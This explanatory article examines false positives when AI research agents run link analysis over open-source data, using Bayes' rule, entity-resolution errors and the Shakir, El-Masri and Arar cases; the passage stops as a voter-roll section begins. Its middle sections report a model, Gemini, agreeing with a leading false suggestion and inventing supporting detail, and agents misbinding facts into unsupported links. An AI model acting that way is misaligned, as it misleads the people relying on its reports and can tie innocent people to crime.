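# False positives when AI research agents run link analysis over open-source data

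## What link analysis is and why it finds connections that do not exist

Link analysis is an investigative method that represents people, organisations, accounts or events as points and their relations as lines, and draws conclusions from the pattern. Police use it to chart criminal groups, banks to look for money laundering, and journalists to trace who is behind a company. Some of the records are secret, such as telephone logs and informants' reports. But much of the work now uses open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is drawn from publicly or commercially available information such as company registers, court judgments, newspapers, social media and databases for sale.

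Research agents now do part of this work. They are language models that plan their own searches, read the results and write up a conclusion with little human direction.

A false positive is a connection that an analyst or agent reports but that does not exist, or does not mean what they report it to mean. For example, if two directors sat on the same board in 2009, reporting them as current partners is a false positive even though the old record is genuine. Carelessness causes some false positives, but others would occur even in careful work because real connections are rare and possible ones are very numerous.

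### An invented investigation

Suppose a lender is considering a loan to a haulage company, Northgate Freight, and asks a research agent whether the company's director, Daniel Marsh, has any connection with fraud. (The companies, people and records are all invented.) The agent takes six steps.

1. Search. It queries a company register, newspaper archives and court judgments for "Daniel Marsh" and "Northgate Freight", and then, since the question is about fraud, for "Marsh fraud".
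2. Extract names. From the pages it opens it collects every person and company, 500 names in all.
3. Resolve identities. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records refer to the same real person or thing. The register has a Daniel Marsh, born in 1971, at Northgate. A notice from 2012 has a "D. Marsh", with no date of birth, as director of Calder Storage, a warehouse firm that has since closed. The agent treats them as one man.
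4. Draw links. Calder Storage had an accountant, Helen Price. A Helen Price also kept the books of a company whose owner, Peter Rudd, went to prison for invoice fraud.
5. Follow paths. The agent now has an unbroken line from Marsh through Calder Storage and Price to Rudd.
6. Write up. "Marsh is linked to the convicted fraudster Peter Rudd through a shared accountant."

Real systems work in a similar way. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found that OSINT agents typically run in a loop called ReAct, short for "reason and act". The model writes out a reasoning step, calls a tool such as a search service, reads the result, and repeats until it reaches its goal or a stopping condition. The most complete design in the review, from Tsinghua University, also stores the people and relations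 it extracts in a graph database and checks its drafts against that graph before finishing. This check can catch a draft that departs from the graph, but it will miss a wrong link already stored there because the draft and the graph will agree.

Human analysts have long worked in much the same order. The *Criminal Intelligence Manual for Analysts* (United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, 2011) divides link analysis into seven steps: assemble the raw data, choose the focus of the chart, enter every name in an association matrix, code each association, count the links of each name, draw a preliminary chart, and redraw it for clarity. The codes distinguish confirmed associations from suspected ones, and part-ownership from membership. The chart shows confirmed links as solid lines and suspected links as dotted ones. A link counts as confirmed only if the information behind it has one of four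 high reliability grades. The agent's sentence about Marsh and Rudd includes none of these details.

### What a drawn line can stand for

"Linked" in that sentence could mean at least four things, and they need very different evidence.

A line can be a claim that two records belong to the same person, as when the agent joins "D. Marsh" to Daniel Marsh. The claim's reliability depends on the candidate pool, meaning all the people or records the agent searches for a match. If the country has 40 men called Daniel Marsh and another 300 called David, Derek or Dominic Marsh, the chance that "D. Marsh" is the director of Northgate is about 1 in 340 from the name alone. A date of birth or a home town would shrink the pool quickly, but the 2012 notice has neither. Banks already face this problem when they search the news for reports that tie their customers to crime. *An Agentic LLM Framework for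 Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) presents an agent for that job and notes that it may conflate people who share a name, or miss one person who appears under several.

Direct contact, meaning that Marsh and Price met, wrote to each other or exchanged money, is a separate claim that requires a record of the contact itself.

More often the records show only a shared attribute, such as an address, an employer or an accountant. In an example from the United Nations manual, two people, Cornell and Erle, are the secretary and the manager of the same social club. The manual notes that no information supports a link between them, although one would expect them to know each other, and it allows the analyst to draw at most a line marked as hypothetical.

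The weakest claim is co-occurrence, which means that two names or items appear in the same document, place, list or period. *Evaluating named entity recognition tools for extracting social networks from novels* describes software that linked characters whenever their names appeared close together. In *A Game of Thrones*, it connected Dany to the book's main group of characters because they talk about her, although she lives in another part of the world and meets none of them in that book.

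A carefully made chart can preserve such differences. Krebs (2002), in *Uncloaking Terrorist Networks*, mapped the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 from newspaper reports and gave each tie one of three strengths: strong for people who had lived or trained together, moderate for those who had travelled or attended meetings together, and weak for a single transaction or an occasional meeting. Krebs also became wary of adding any ties after several stories about a Detroit cell, published with great fanfare, proved false within a week.

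A report can also go wrong after the agent has picked the right person. Misbinding means attaching a true fact to the wrong person, thing, role or time. *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes agents that settle on one entity and then make claims about it that the evidence does not support, sometimes while completing the task correctly. The lender's agent might open the correct register entry for Daniel Marsh and still write that he once ran a warehouse firm, because it had read that about D. Marsh on another page.

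### Rare links and Bayes' rule

Suppose the agent now compares each of 100 of Marsh's associates with each of 100 people named in fraud judgments, looking for business ties. That makes 10,000 pairs, 10 of which really have such a tie. The base rate is the share of real connections among all the cases examined, before considering any evidence. Here it is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.

The agent's method has a recall of 90%, meaning it reports 90% of real connections, and a false positive rate of 1%, meaning it reports 1% of unconnected pairs as connected. It therefore finds 9 of the 10 real connections, but also reports about 100 of the 9,990 unconnected pairs. The lender receives about 109 reported connections, of which 9 are real. The method's precision, the share of reported connections that are real, is a little over 8%.

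Bayes' rule gives the result for any such figures. Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate. Then

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

which here is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 0.083.

In the example, about 92% of the reports are wrong even though the false positive rate is 1%, because that rate is a share of the unrelated pairs tested, not of the reports. Finding every real tie would raise precision only from 8% to 9%. Lowering the false positive rate helps much more. Precision would be about 47% at a rate of 0.1%, and would reach 90% at a rate of 0.01%.

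The same rule has a form that suits single pieces of evidence. The likelihood ratio says how much more probable the evidence is if the connection is real than if it is not. A report from this method has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. Before the report, the odds on a tie between a given pair are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 90 gives 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. So evidence that is 90 times likelier under a real tie still leaves the tie improbable. A second piece of evidence of equal strength would bring the odds to about 8 to 1 in favour, provided that it is independent of the first. Two newspapers that reprint one agency story do not qualify. (Record-linkage programs add up such ratios on a logarithmic scale and call them match weights.)

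The base rate also explains why link charts look so convincing after the fact. Krebs began with 19 men already known to have carried out a plot together. If half of all pairs in such a group had a real tie, the method with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 99%. The same kind of evidence gave a precision of 8% in the lender's search. Krebs observed that network analysis had so far succeeded more in prosecuting crimes than in preventing them, and that investigators found the hijackers' connections quickly once they knew whom to look at. A search for plotters in a whole population starts without that knowledge.

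### Counting the comparisons

Base rates in link analysis are low mainly because there are so many pairs of names. Each of n names can pair with n − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so n names make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 500 names in the agent's file make 124,750 pairs.

If an unconnected pair has a 0.001 probability of sharing some coincidence, such as having once rented offices in the same building, that coincidence will occur about 125 times among the 124,750 pairs that 500 names produce. Each case, viewed alone, could truthfully be called a one-in-a-thousand coincidence. With 1,000 names there are 499,500 pairs and about 500 such coincidences. Real ties do not multiply this way, because a director with twenty business partners does not gain another twenty when the agent opens more documents. Other things being equal, precision therefore falls as the file grows. An agent also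 rarely looks for only one kind of coincidence. If it looks for ten kinds, including a shared school, telephone number or conference, and each is as rare as the shared building, it should expect about 1,250 spurious links from the original 500 names.

An article on coincidence in the mathematics magazine Plus explains that an event with a small probability p at each of N opportunities will occur Np times on average, which can be a sizeable number however small p is. In a big enough sample, nearly any astonishing event will probably turn up, which Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller (1989) called the law of truly large numbers. According to CHANCE, a university course on probability in the news, people find such events too implausible to be accidents and look for an explanation in predestination or extrasensory perception. An investigator who finds such a coincidence will more likely suspect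 a conspiracy.

*Mining of Massive Datasets*, by Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, gives an example in which police believe that conspirators meet in hotels. They search 1,000 days of hotel records for pairs of people who were at the same hotel on two different days. There are a billion people, 100,000 hotels and no conspirators. Each person visits a hotel one day in a hundred and picks it at random. The probability that two given people both visit a hotel on a given day is 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴. The probability that they visit the same one is 10⁻⁹, and the probability that this happens on each of two given days is 10⁻¹⁸. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of people and 5 × 10⁵ pairs of days. Multiplying these counts by 10⁻¹⁸ gives about 250,000 pairs of innocent people who look like conspirators. If the results also included ten real pairs, the precision of the search would be 0.004%.

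Leskovec and colleagues draw a rule from this that they call Bonferroni's principle. If random data would produce many more hits than the number of real cases you hope to find, you can expect almost everything you find to be bogus. A narrower definition of a hit can make the search useful again. If the police require three shared days instead of two, the expected number of innocent pairs drops from 250,000 to about 0.08. But recall also falls, because the search now misses conspirators who met only twice.

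A null model is a calculation of how many connections chance alone would produce in the same data. The null model for the hotels is simple because it assumes that everybody chooses at random, but real choices follow patterns. Lawyers at a conference, for example, fill the same hotel and come back the next year. Coincidences among people with the same profession, town or language are therefore more common than a random model predicts, and a null model for real documents, such as the Epstein files, has to allow for that.

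A low false positive rate can also add as many links as a much higher miss rate removes. According to *Statistical inference links data and theory in network science*, spurious links equal missing links in number when the false positive rate is the number of missed links divided by the number of unlinked pairs. Suppose the 500 names in the earlier example have 1,000 real links among them. If the agent misses a tenth of the real links, it loses 100 lines. A false positive rate of 0.08% adds 100 wrong lines, so the finished chart has the same number of lines as the true one.

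### Chains and mergers

The path from Marsh to Rudd depends on five claims: Daniel Marsh is the D. Marsh in the 2012 notice; D. Marsh actually directed Calder Storage, rather than just lending his name to a form; Helen Price was its accountant; she is the same Helen Price who kept the other company's books; and the Peter Rudd who owned that company is the one who went to prison. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of each claim and is well calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. If the five claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. At 80% each, it would be 0.33.

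The figure of 0.59 assumes that the five claims are independent, which is often false because several may come from the same faulty page. Without that assumption, the probability that all five are true can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. In either case, it is no higher than the probability of the least certain claim, and usually much lower. Even if all five are true, the shared accountant is weak evidence that Marsh ever heard of Rudd, so 0.59 should not be read as the probability that he did.

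Wrongly merging two people does more damage than drawing one wrong line. Suppose the directors of Northgate and Calder Storage are different men named Marsh, with 12 and 15 business contacts respectively and none in common. Merging them produces a single Marsh with 27 contacts. This creates 27 false ties, because each man acquires the other's contacts. It also creates 12 × 15 = 180 false two-step paths, each linking a contact of one man to a contact of the other.

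Software can produce such mergers without comparing the records it ends up joining. *Case Count Metric for Comparative Analysis of Entity Resolution Results* (2026) explains the usual mechanism, transitive closure. If record A matches B and B matches C, then A and C become one entity, even if they do not match each other. Every pair of records in the merged group counts as a link, so one false match between a group of four records and a group of three creates 12 false links. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) gives an example with three records of restaurants called Sakura Sushi. One record contains little more than the name, so it matches both of the others, and the software merges a restaurant in Portland with one in Seattle. The 2012 notice about "D. Marsh" has the same effect because a record with few details can match many others.

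Several remedies look beyond the single match. In *Entity Resolution in Practice*, each record joins only its best-scoring neighbour, and one piece of contrary evidence is enough to block a later merger of groups. According to the paper, transitive closure is safe when more than 90% of the individual matches are right, but produces enormous false clusters when fewer than 50% are. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026), which links patients' medical records, suggests examining the shape of the graph, since two dense clusters joined by a single line are probably two people. The drawback, which the paper notes, is that one very strong match can be correct even when no other links support it. Checking neighbouring records also seems to have a limited effect. *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) uses them to override a language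 model's early mistakes, but on a set of film records this removed only about 12% of the model's early false matches.

Fegley and Torvik (2013), in *Has Large-Scale Named-Entity Network Analysis Been Resting on a Flawed Assumption?*, measured how mergers affect a whole network. They took biomedical papers from 2003 to 2007 in which each author's true identity had already been worked out, and treated everyone with the same surname and initials as one person. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often two of a person's contacts are also in contact with each other, fell from 0.265 to 0.066. This fits the 180 false paths through Marsh, since a merged person's contacts come from separate groups. The opposite error, splitting one author into several because of variant spellings, had relatively little effect. An agent that is unsure whether two records are one person therefore usually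 does less harm by keeping them apart.

### Short paths join almost everyone

A large enough chart will contain a path between most pairs of people, even if it has no errors. Suppose everyone has 100 acquaintances and no two people's circles overlap. Marsh then has 100 people one step away, 10,000 two steps away, a million at three steps, 100 million at four, and 10 billion at five, which is more than are alive. Real circles overlap heavily, which slows the growth, but a few ties between distant circles offset much of this. *Social Network Analysis as an Approach to Combat Terrorism* cites the best-known evidence, Stanley Milgram's finding that about six acquaintances were enough to connect most people, which is the origin of the phrase "six degrees of separation".

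A few added ties can make the paths through a network much shorter. In Krebs's map of the hijackers, the average path between two of them was 4.75 steps when the map included only their old and trusted contacts. Adding six ties from meetings reduced the average to 2.79. False ties shorten paths in the same way, so a few errors can put two unrelated groups only a few steps apart.

Some points also lie on a very large number of paths for ordinary reasons. If Helen Price keeps the books of 200 firms, then all 19,900 pairs of her clients share an accountant. Banks, law firms and the agencies that register companies at their own address link even more pairs of clients in the same way.

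Under Bayes' rule, finding a path between two people barely changes the odds that they are truly connected, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. If all truly connected pairs have a path of five steps or fewer, and 95% of unconnected pairs do too, then finding one multiplies the odds of a true connection by about 1.05. A path is informative only when its links are of a kind that unconnected people seldom have. Krebs cautioned against guilt by association, since a link to a terrorist is a reason to investigate but does not prove guilt.

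### What a research agent changes

Human analysts have always been subject to this arithmetic, but an agent first changes the number of comparisons. The sample matrix in the United Nations manual has eight names and therefore 28 pairs, few enough for an analyst to think about each one. The lender's agent has 124,750 pairs within reach after a single round of searching, and each interesting name leads to another search and more names. The agent can run into the problem without going through every pair, because it only has to notice whichever coincidences are there.

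The agent then usually reports only the pairs that matched. The lender reads one sentence about a shared accountant and weighs it as if the agent had checked only that connection. The match would look weaker if the report mentioned the hundreds of other names that the agent could equally well have tied to some fraud case. The searches add to the bias. A query for "Marsh fraud" returns pages where the two words occur together, even if they are about a different Marsh, so the agent's own query partly creates the co-occurrence it reports.

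An agent may also name a match when the evidence is too weak. Declining to do so is called abstention, and some widely used models of 2025 were poor at it. In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, staff of the human rights organisation WITNESS describe asking Google's Gemini to trace an AI-generated video to its source. Gemini found nothing similar but supplied irrelevant information instead of saying so. In another test, it correctly recognised a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when the question was neutral. When the testers suggested that the picture came from the Los Angeles fires, Gemini agreed and invented supporting detail. These tests concerned images, but the lender's question, whether Marsh has "any connection with fraud", is leading in the same way.

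Little is known about how often such agents report false connections in real investigations. Palmieri and colleagues found that more than twenty of the studies in their review named hallucination, a model's production of false or unsupported statements, as a concern, but only one had measured its rate in an OSINT system from start to finish. That study found a rate of 4% on a private, curated collection of documents, and the system failed to complete 11% of its tasks. Palmieri and colleagues regard the 4% as a lower bound, obtained under favourable conditions. They also found no shared benchmark for comparing systems, little research on the verification and reporting stages, and no agent whose developers had tested it on deliberately false material. Yet open-source data does contain misinformation; one study in their review put its share at 9% of 1.96 million posts from 48 OSINT communities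 on Twitter.

Even a reliable hallucination rate would miss much of the problem, because it covers only statements that are fabricated or unsupported. In the Marsh report, the agent could cite a genuine page for the directorship of Calder Storage, for the accountant and for Rudd's conviction. A checker who compared each statement with its page could approve them all and miss the agent's error, which was to treat two men as one.

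## Three wrong links in counter-terrorism files: Shakir, El-Masri and Arar

Governments have also confused one man with another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials and commentators mistook Shakir, a contact of the hijackers, for an officer in Saddam Hussein's militia, and the CIA imprisoned El-Masri, a German, because a suspect used his name. Canadian police identified Maher Arar correctly and linked him to someone he did know, but they told US agencies that the acquaintance meant far more than it did.

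### Shakir: the same names in a different order

In early 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the September 11 hijackers, flew to Kuala Lumpur for a meeting where al-Qaeda may have done some of the early planning for the attacks. An Iraqi named Ahmad Hikmat Shakir met him at the airport. After the invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon analyst found a similar name on captured lists of officers in Saddam Hussein's Fedayeen militia. If both names belonged to the same man, an Iraqi officer had helped the hijackers.

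According to a Newsday report reposted on a blog, The Daily Iota (2004), the claim appeared in a Wall Street Journal editorial on 27 May 2004 and then in the Weekly Standard, which credited an analyst in an intelligence unit under Douglas Feith, an undersecretary of defense. On 1 June a member of the House of Representatives put an article on Iraq and al-Qaeda from the same issue of the magazine into the Congressional Record (2004). On 20 June John Lehman, a member of the commission investigating the attacks, said on television that captured documents indicated a lieutenant colonel in the Fedayeen was a prominent member of al-Qaeda.

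United Press International (2004) gave the colonel's name as Ahmed Hikmat Shakir and reported that it was the same as the other man's. But the names were not the same. Cole (2004), in *Neocons can't Spell*, set them side by side:

| Position | Man in Kuala Lumpur | Militia officer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ahmad | Hikmat |
| Second | Hikmat | Shakir |
| Third | Shakir | Ahmad |
| Fourth | Azzawi | (none) |

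The man in Kuala Lumpur has all three of the officer's names, but each is in a different position. The order matters because an Iraqi man's own name commonly comes first, followed by his father's and his grandfather's. By that convention, the man in Kuala Lumpur is Ahmad, son of Hikmat, and the officer is Hikmat, son of Shakir. Cole treats the last element as the family name, which is Azzawi for the man in Kuala Lumpur and Ahmad for the officer. On either reading, they look like different people.

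A program that ignores word order would score the officer's name as a complete match, while one that compares position by position would find no match at all. Ignoring the order also makes coincidences more likely. Three different names have six possible orders, so the search accepts six full names instead of one. If all six were equally common, it would produce six times as many chance matches. (The rate at which different people share a name is a subject for the voter-roll case.)

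The claim's supporters did express some doubt. Lehman said that the identification still needed confirming. The Washington Post then quoted a senior administration official who thought the allegation might rest on confusion over Iraqi names, according to OODA Loop's *Al Qaeda Link To Iraq May Be Confusion Over Names*. The Weekly Standard replied a day later, in what is now the Washington Examiner's *Who Is Ahmed Hikmat Shakir?* (2004), that both it and the Journal had acknowledged that the two might be different men. That is fair, but a general warning helps readers little if the report prints the two names as identical. Readers could have seen the problem if the names had been printed in their original order.

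The 9/11 Commission rejected the identification in a footnote to its final report, which National Review Online (2005) quotes. In September 2001 the colonel was in Iraq while Shakir was in police custody in Qatar. The footnote cites a CIA briefing of 22 June 2004 and the Post's story of the same day. These sources may not be independent, since the Post's official could have relied on the same CIA analysis. The National Review Online article calls the footnote a "shameful misdirection". Still, if the two locations are right, the colonel and Shakir are different men, however similar their names. The locations do not show whether Shakir had some other tie to the Iraqi government, which would need separate evidence.

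Al-Qaeda members were also probably very rare among Saddam Hussein's officers, and with such a low base rate, identifying one required stronger evidence than a rearranged name. The CIA had found no established, formal relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and the Senate Intelligence Committee judged that conclusion reasonable in July 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq-Al Qaeda Link Discounted*. The committee's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) found that Saddam distrusted al-Qaeda, refused its requests for support and ordered that Iraq should not deal with it, according to a floor statement in the Congressional Record (2006).

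The claim mainly harmed the public debate about whether the war had been justified, because for several weeks people cited a mistaken identification as evidence of an alliance. The claim did not cause the war, which had begun more than a year earlier.

### El-Masri: a genuine passport in an unopened box

On 31 December 2003 Macedonian authorities arrested Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen of Lebanese descent, at the border with Serbia. According to the German broadcaster DW, they held him in a Skopje hotel for three weeks and then handed him to the CIA, which flew him to a secret prison in Kabul.

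According to the CIA Inspector General's *The Rendition and Detention of German Citizen Khalid al-Masri* (2007), the agency wanted El-Masri because officers at Alec Station, the CIA unit that pursued Osama bin Laden, believed he was a suspect who used the alias "Khalid al-Masri". They also believed he was travelling on a false German passport. The name was his own. "Al-Masri" means "the Egyptian", so it is both an ordinary surname and an obvious alias.

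The identification therefore depended on the passport. A man who uses a name as an alias presumably has a different real one, so a genuine passport in the name of Khaled El-Masri would be evidence that its holder was not the suspect. El-Masri told his interrogators that the passport was real and suggested they ask the German government. But the CIA's experts did not examine it until early March 2004. An officer who had interviewed him found it in an unopened box on a colleague's desk at Alec Station and took it to the experts, who determined that it was genuine.

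The CIA had considered that El-Masri might not be the suspect, but it did not plan to release him in that case. A January cable outlined three possible outcomes. In one, he was not the suspect but still appeared to have links to al-Qaeda, and the CIA could hand him to the US military. Alec Station objected that the military would register him, notify the Red Cross and have no grounds to hold him until someone had established his identity, so he might be free within hours. The weak evidence was therefore a reason to keep him in CIA custody, where no outsider would examine it.

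A presidential order allowed the CIA to detain people who posed a continuing serious threat or were planning terrorist acts. The only claim in the cable that approved El-Masri's transfer was that he knew information that could help capture other al-Qaeda operatives who posed such a threat. This is a kind of misbinding, because the threat came from other people but appeared in the paragraph that justified detaining him. The Inspector General found that this justification did not meet the legal standard and that the agency had used it for other detainees too. The evidence behind it, El-Masri's supposed connection to an al-Qaeda operative in Sudan, was also tenuous and circumstantial, and Alec Station exaggerated it.

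By the beginning of February, officers at the prison had concluded that El-Masri was not a terrorist, and they asked headquarters why the agency was still holding him. Alec Station replied that it could not resolve whether he had terrorist ties. That reply would justify holding anybody, since no prisoner can prove he has no such ties. The two officers most involved insisted they "knew he was bad", and senior managers deferred to Alec Station's expert.

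CIA headquarters accepted in mid-March that it had no basis for holding El-Masri. It then spent more than two months arguing about how to return him, partly because senior managers wanted to avoid telling the German government. REDRESS's *Khaled El-Masri v Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia (third party intervention)* dates his release, in Albania, to 28 May 2004, 149 days after his arrest. About half of those days came after the agency had recognised its error.

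El-Masri lost 50 pounds in custody, went on hunger strike and had thoughts of suicide. He compared his situation to a Kafka novel, because he could not prove his innocence without knowing the charge. The CIA gave him 14,500 euros, which The Local describes as payment for his silence. According to the Inspector General, he had to promise not to tell the media or local authorities what had happened.

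The official findings differ on how the CIA treated El-Masri. The Inspector General found no evidence of physical abuse in CIA custody and judged that the transfer had followed the agency's protocols. In *El-Masri v. the Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held Macedonia responsible for his ill-treatment in the hotel and for failing to prevent the CIA team from ill-treating him at Skopje airport, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *El Masri vs former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia*.

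The South China Morning Post's *Snatched, hurt and innocent life ruined* counts El-Masri's case among 26 mistaken detentions identified in a 2014 US Senate report. When his lawyer last saw him, El-Masri was broke and alone, and had spent time in jail and in a psychiatric ward.

### Arar: how an acquaintance became membership of al-Qaeda

Maher Arar, a telecommunications engineer in Ottawa, came to the attention of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) because he met Abdullah Almalki. A new RCMP unit, Project A-O Canada, was investigating Almalki, whom it suspected of working for al-Qaeda. On 12 October 2001 its officers watched the two men meet at Mango's Café, walk together in the rain and talk for 20 minutes. The unit then searched public sources for background on Arar and obtained his rental application from the landlord's management company. The application listed Almalki as his emergency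 contact.

The Arar Commission's *Report of the Events Relating to Maher Arar* (2006), from a Canadian public inquiry, found that this was enough to make Arar a "person of interest", meaning someone worth interviewing as a possible witness. The unit never considered him a suspect. The evidence showed that the two men knew each other, perhaps well, but it was much weaker evidence of terrorism, because people meet their friends and list them as emergency contacts whether or not either has anything to hide. In terms of Bayes' rule, the rental application has a high likelihood ratio for friendship and one not much above 1 for a shared plot. Almalki himself was only suspected of belonging to al-Qaeda, and the police never charged him with any offence.

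In the documents that passed between the agencies, Arar's status became steadily more serious:

| Date | Document | Description of Arar |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | RCMP requests for Canadian and US border alerts | One of a group of Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda |
| January 2002 | Renewed border alert | Suspected of belonging to or being connected to a terrorist organisation |
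| April 2002 | RCMP case database, given to US agencies | Suspect, target, principal subject |
| May 2002 | RCMP presentation in Washington | Listed with the main suspects; had refused an interview |
| 26 September 2002 | RCMP questions, faxed to the FBI | Near Washington on 11 September 2001; refused an interview and soon left Canada suddenly |
| 3 October 2002 | Query from a US official | Al-Qaeda operative |
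| 4 October 2002 | RCMP reply | No links to al-Qaeda shown |
| 7 October 2002 | US removal order | Member of al-Qaeda |

The first label came from a list in a letter to the customs services. The letter stated that the unit was investigating "Islamic Extremist individuals suspected of being linked to the Al Qaeda terrorist movement", and then gave names and vehicles. It thus described everyone on the list this way, including Arar's wife, Monia Mazigh, although the RCMP knew nothing about her except that she was married to him. An inspector suggested to the Arar Commission that moving the word "suspected" forward, so that it also covered the extremism, would have solved the problem. The Commission disagreed because the unit had no information about the couple's religious views.

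A diagram contained a similar mistake. It correctly showed a direct link between Arar and Almalki, but was titled "Bin Laden's Associates: Al Qaeda Organization in Ottawa". The United Nations manual's solid and dotted lines would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the title.

Small factual errors added to the impression. Almalki's brother told officers he was not sure whether the two men did business together, but the officers noted that they did. One report stated that Arar had travelled from Quebec for the café meeting, although he lived in Ottawa. He agreed to an interview on conditions his lawyer set, but the unit reported this as a refusal. It described his departure for Tunisia as sudden and soon after the request, although he left five months later. He was also wrongly reported to have been near Washington on the day of the attacks. Officers often argued that every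 detail was worth sharing because it might complete a picture, and the Arar Commission responded that if details are important, they should be accurate.

### How the caveats fell away

In police work, a caveat is a written restriction on how the recipient may use or pass on information. It is not a warning that the information may be false. RCMP policy separately required officers to screen material for relevance and label each source's reliability. Project A-O Canada dropped both safeguards.

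This happened because the RCMP's senior officers passed down an information-sharing arrangement by word of mouth. Canadian and American agencies had agreed soon after the attacks to share information promptly. The senior officers did not intend to change the RCMP's policies, but by the time the arrangement reached the unit, its managers understood that "caveats were down" and that they could send everything unscreened. They also thought they could pass on other agencies' restricted information without permission. Canada's security intelligence service had not agreed to this and continued to attach caveats to its own documents, as the American agencies often did.

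In April 2002 the unit gave the Americans its entire case database on three compact discs, with no caveats. The discs included the border-alert letter, so US agencies received the false description a second time and could reasonably have thought that the RCMP still stood behind it. An analyst who found the same description in a customs file and a police database might think two sources confirmed it, although both copies came from one careless letter.

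On 26 September 2002, US officials detained Arar as he changed planes in New York. On 4 October, the RCMP unit answered their questions accurately, writing that it had not completed a link analysis on him and could not show links to al-Qaeda. This was the first document about Arar that the unit had sent with a caveat. The Arar Commission found this ironic, because the recipients needed permission to pass on the statement that helped him but not the earlier claims that harmed him. The reply withdrew none of those claims. Three days later, a US immigration official ordered his removal as a member of al-Qaeda.

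American officials flew Arar to Jordan. He was then driven to Syria, where he was born, and Syrian officials tortured him and held him for almost a year. The Arar Commission concluded that US authorities very likely relied on the RCMP's information. It could not be certain because the United States refused to take part in the inquiry.

The torture also created new evidence against Arar. Syrian intelligence gave Canada's ambassador a summary of a statement in which he said that he had attended a training camp in Afghanistan in 1993. The foreign ministry passed it to the police without warning that it was probably a product of torture. By April 2003 the head of the RCMP had been told in a briefing note that Arar had "volunteered" the information. A reader who did not know where the statement came from might have taken it as independent support for the original suspicion, but Arar would probably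 never have made it without that suspicion.

It took a public inquiry to correct the record. The inquiry found no evidence that Arar had committed any offence or threatened Canada's security. By then he had lost his engineer's income and gone on social assistance, and officials had leaked damaging stories about him to the press. Even after the inquiry, the United States refused repeated Canadian requests to take him off its watch list, according to IRPP's *Arar*.

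Better identity checks would have prevented the first two errors. Full names in the right order and records of where each man was in September 2001 distinguish Shakir from the colonel, and El-Masri's genuine passport distinguishes him from the suspect. Such checks would not have helped Arar, because the RCMP had his correct name, address and photograph, and he really did know Almalki. The RCMP needed to report only what the evidence showed, such as "Arar knows Almalki and named him as an emergency contact; nothing shows that he knew of any crime." A later section discusses how an agent should report a connection.

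### The argument that a missed link costs lives

Officials had a serious reason for acting on weak evidence, because in late 2001 they feared a second wave of attacks. The Arar Commission accepted that this fear had some foundation, and it strongly endorsed sharing information between countries. A senior RCMP officer told the inquiry that the police might even have a duty to share what they knew if that could prevent a crime. Some of his colleagues argued that the danger had made it impractical to screen documents or attach caveats.

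The argument can be put in numbers. Let p be the probability that a suspected link is real, L the cost of ignoring a real one and C the cost of acting against an innocent person. Acting has the lower expected cost when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If missing a plotter is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly holding an innocent man for five months, detention is the better choice whenever p, the probability that the man is a plotter, is above about 0.1%. Anyone who accepts that ratio will therefore tolerate many false positives.

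But the formula considers only acting on the link or ignoring it, and there is usually time to check it first. Suppose p is 1%, and count five months of wrongful detention as a harm of 1. Detaining the man without checking has an expected harm of 0.99. Holding him for one week while someone examines his passport has an expected harm of about 0.05, if the check clears every innocent man. If the check also mistakenly clears a real plotter with probability m, that adds 0.01 × m × 1,000, or 10m. Checking is therefore better than detaining him outright as long as it clears fewer than about 9% of real plotters. The danger of missing a plotter justifies skipping the check only if the check is less reliable than that.

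Checking El-Masri's passport would have carried almost no risk, because he was in custody throughout. The CIA had the necessary experts on staff. Shakir's case was even less urgent, because the alleged link concerned a meeting more than four years earlier and an officer of a regime that had already fallen. Waiting for CIA specialists to brief the 9/11 Commission, which they did two days after Lehman's broadcast, would have endangered nobody.

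In January 2002 Canadian police searched seven homes and seized 26 computer hard drives, almost 100 discs and some 20,000 pages of documents. They did not have enough staff to analyse it all quickly, and the Arar Commission agreed that they had to send it to the Americans unscreened. The Commission did not accept short staffing as an excuse for how they shared the rest of the database, which was much smaller and which the unit had probably already reviewed. Attaching a caveat was simple and quick in either case. The Commission also did not accept that officers had been too busy to word the border-alert letter properly.

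Exaggerating a link does not help investigators find plotters. The RCMP could have watched Arar, asked to interview him and told the Americans about the café meeting while accurately describing him as a person of interest. A false link can also make investigators more likely to miss a real one. In February 2004, officers at the prison in Afghanistan complained to headquarters that time spent on El-Masri was keeping them from detainees who clearly had useful information.

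## Matching voters by name and birth date: the Crosscheck programme

In a file of a few thousand people, two records with the same full name and date of birth usually belong to one person, but a file of millions contains many such pairs that belong to different people. From 2005 to 2017, a group of US states searched their voter rolls for these pairs through the Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck programme, and researchers later worked out how many of the matches were real.

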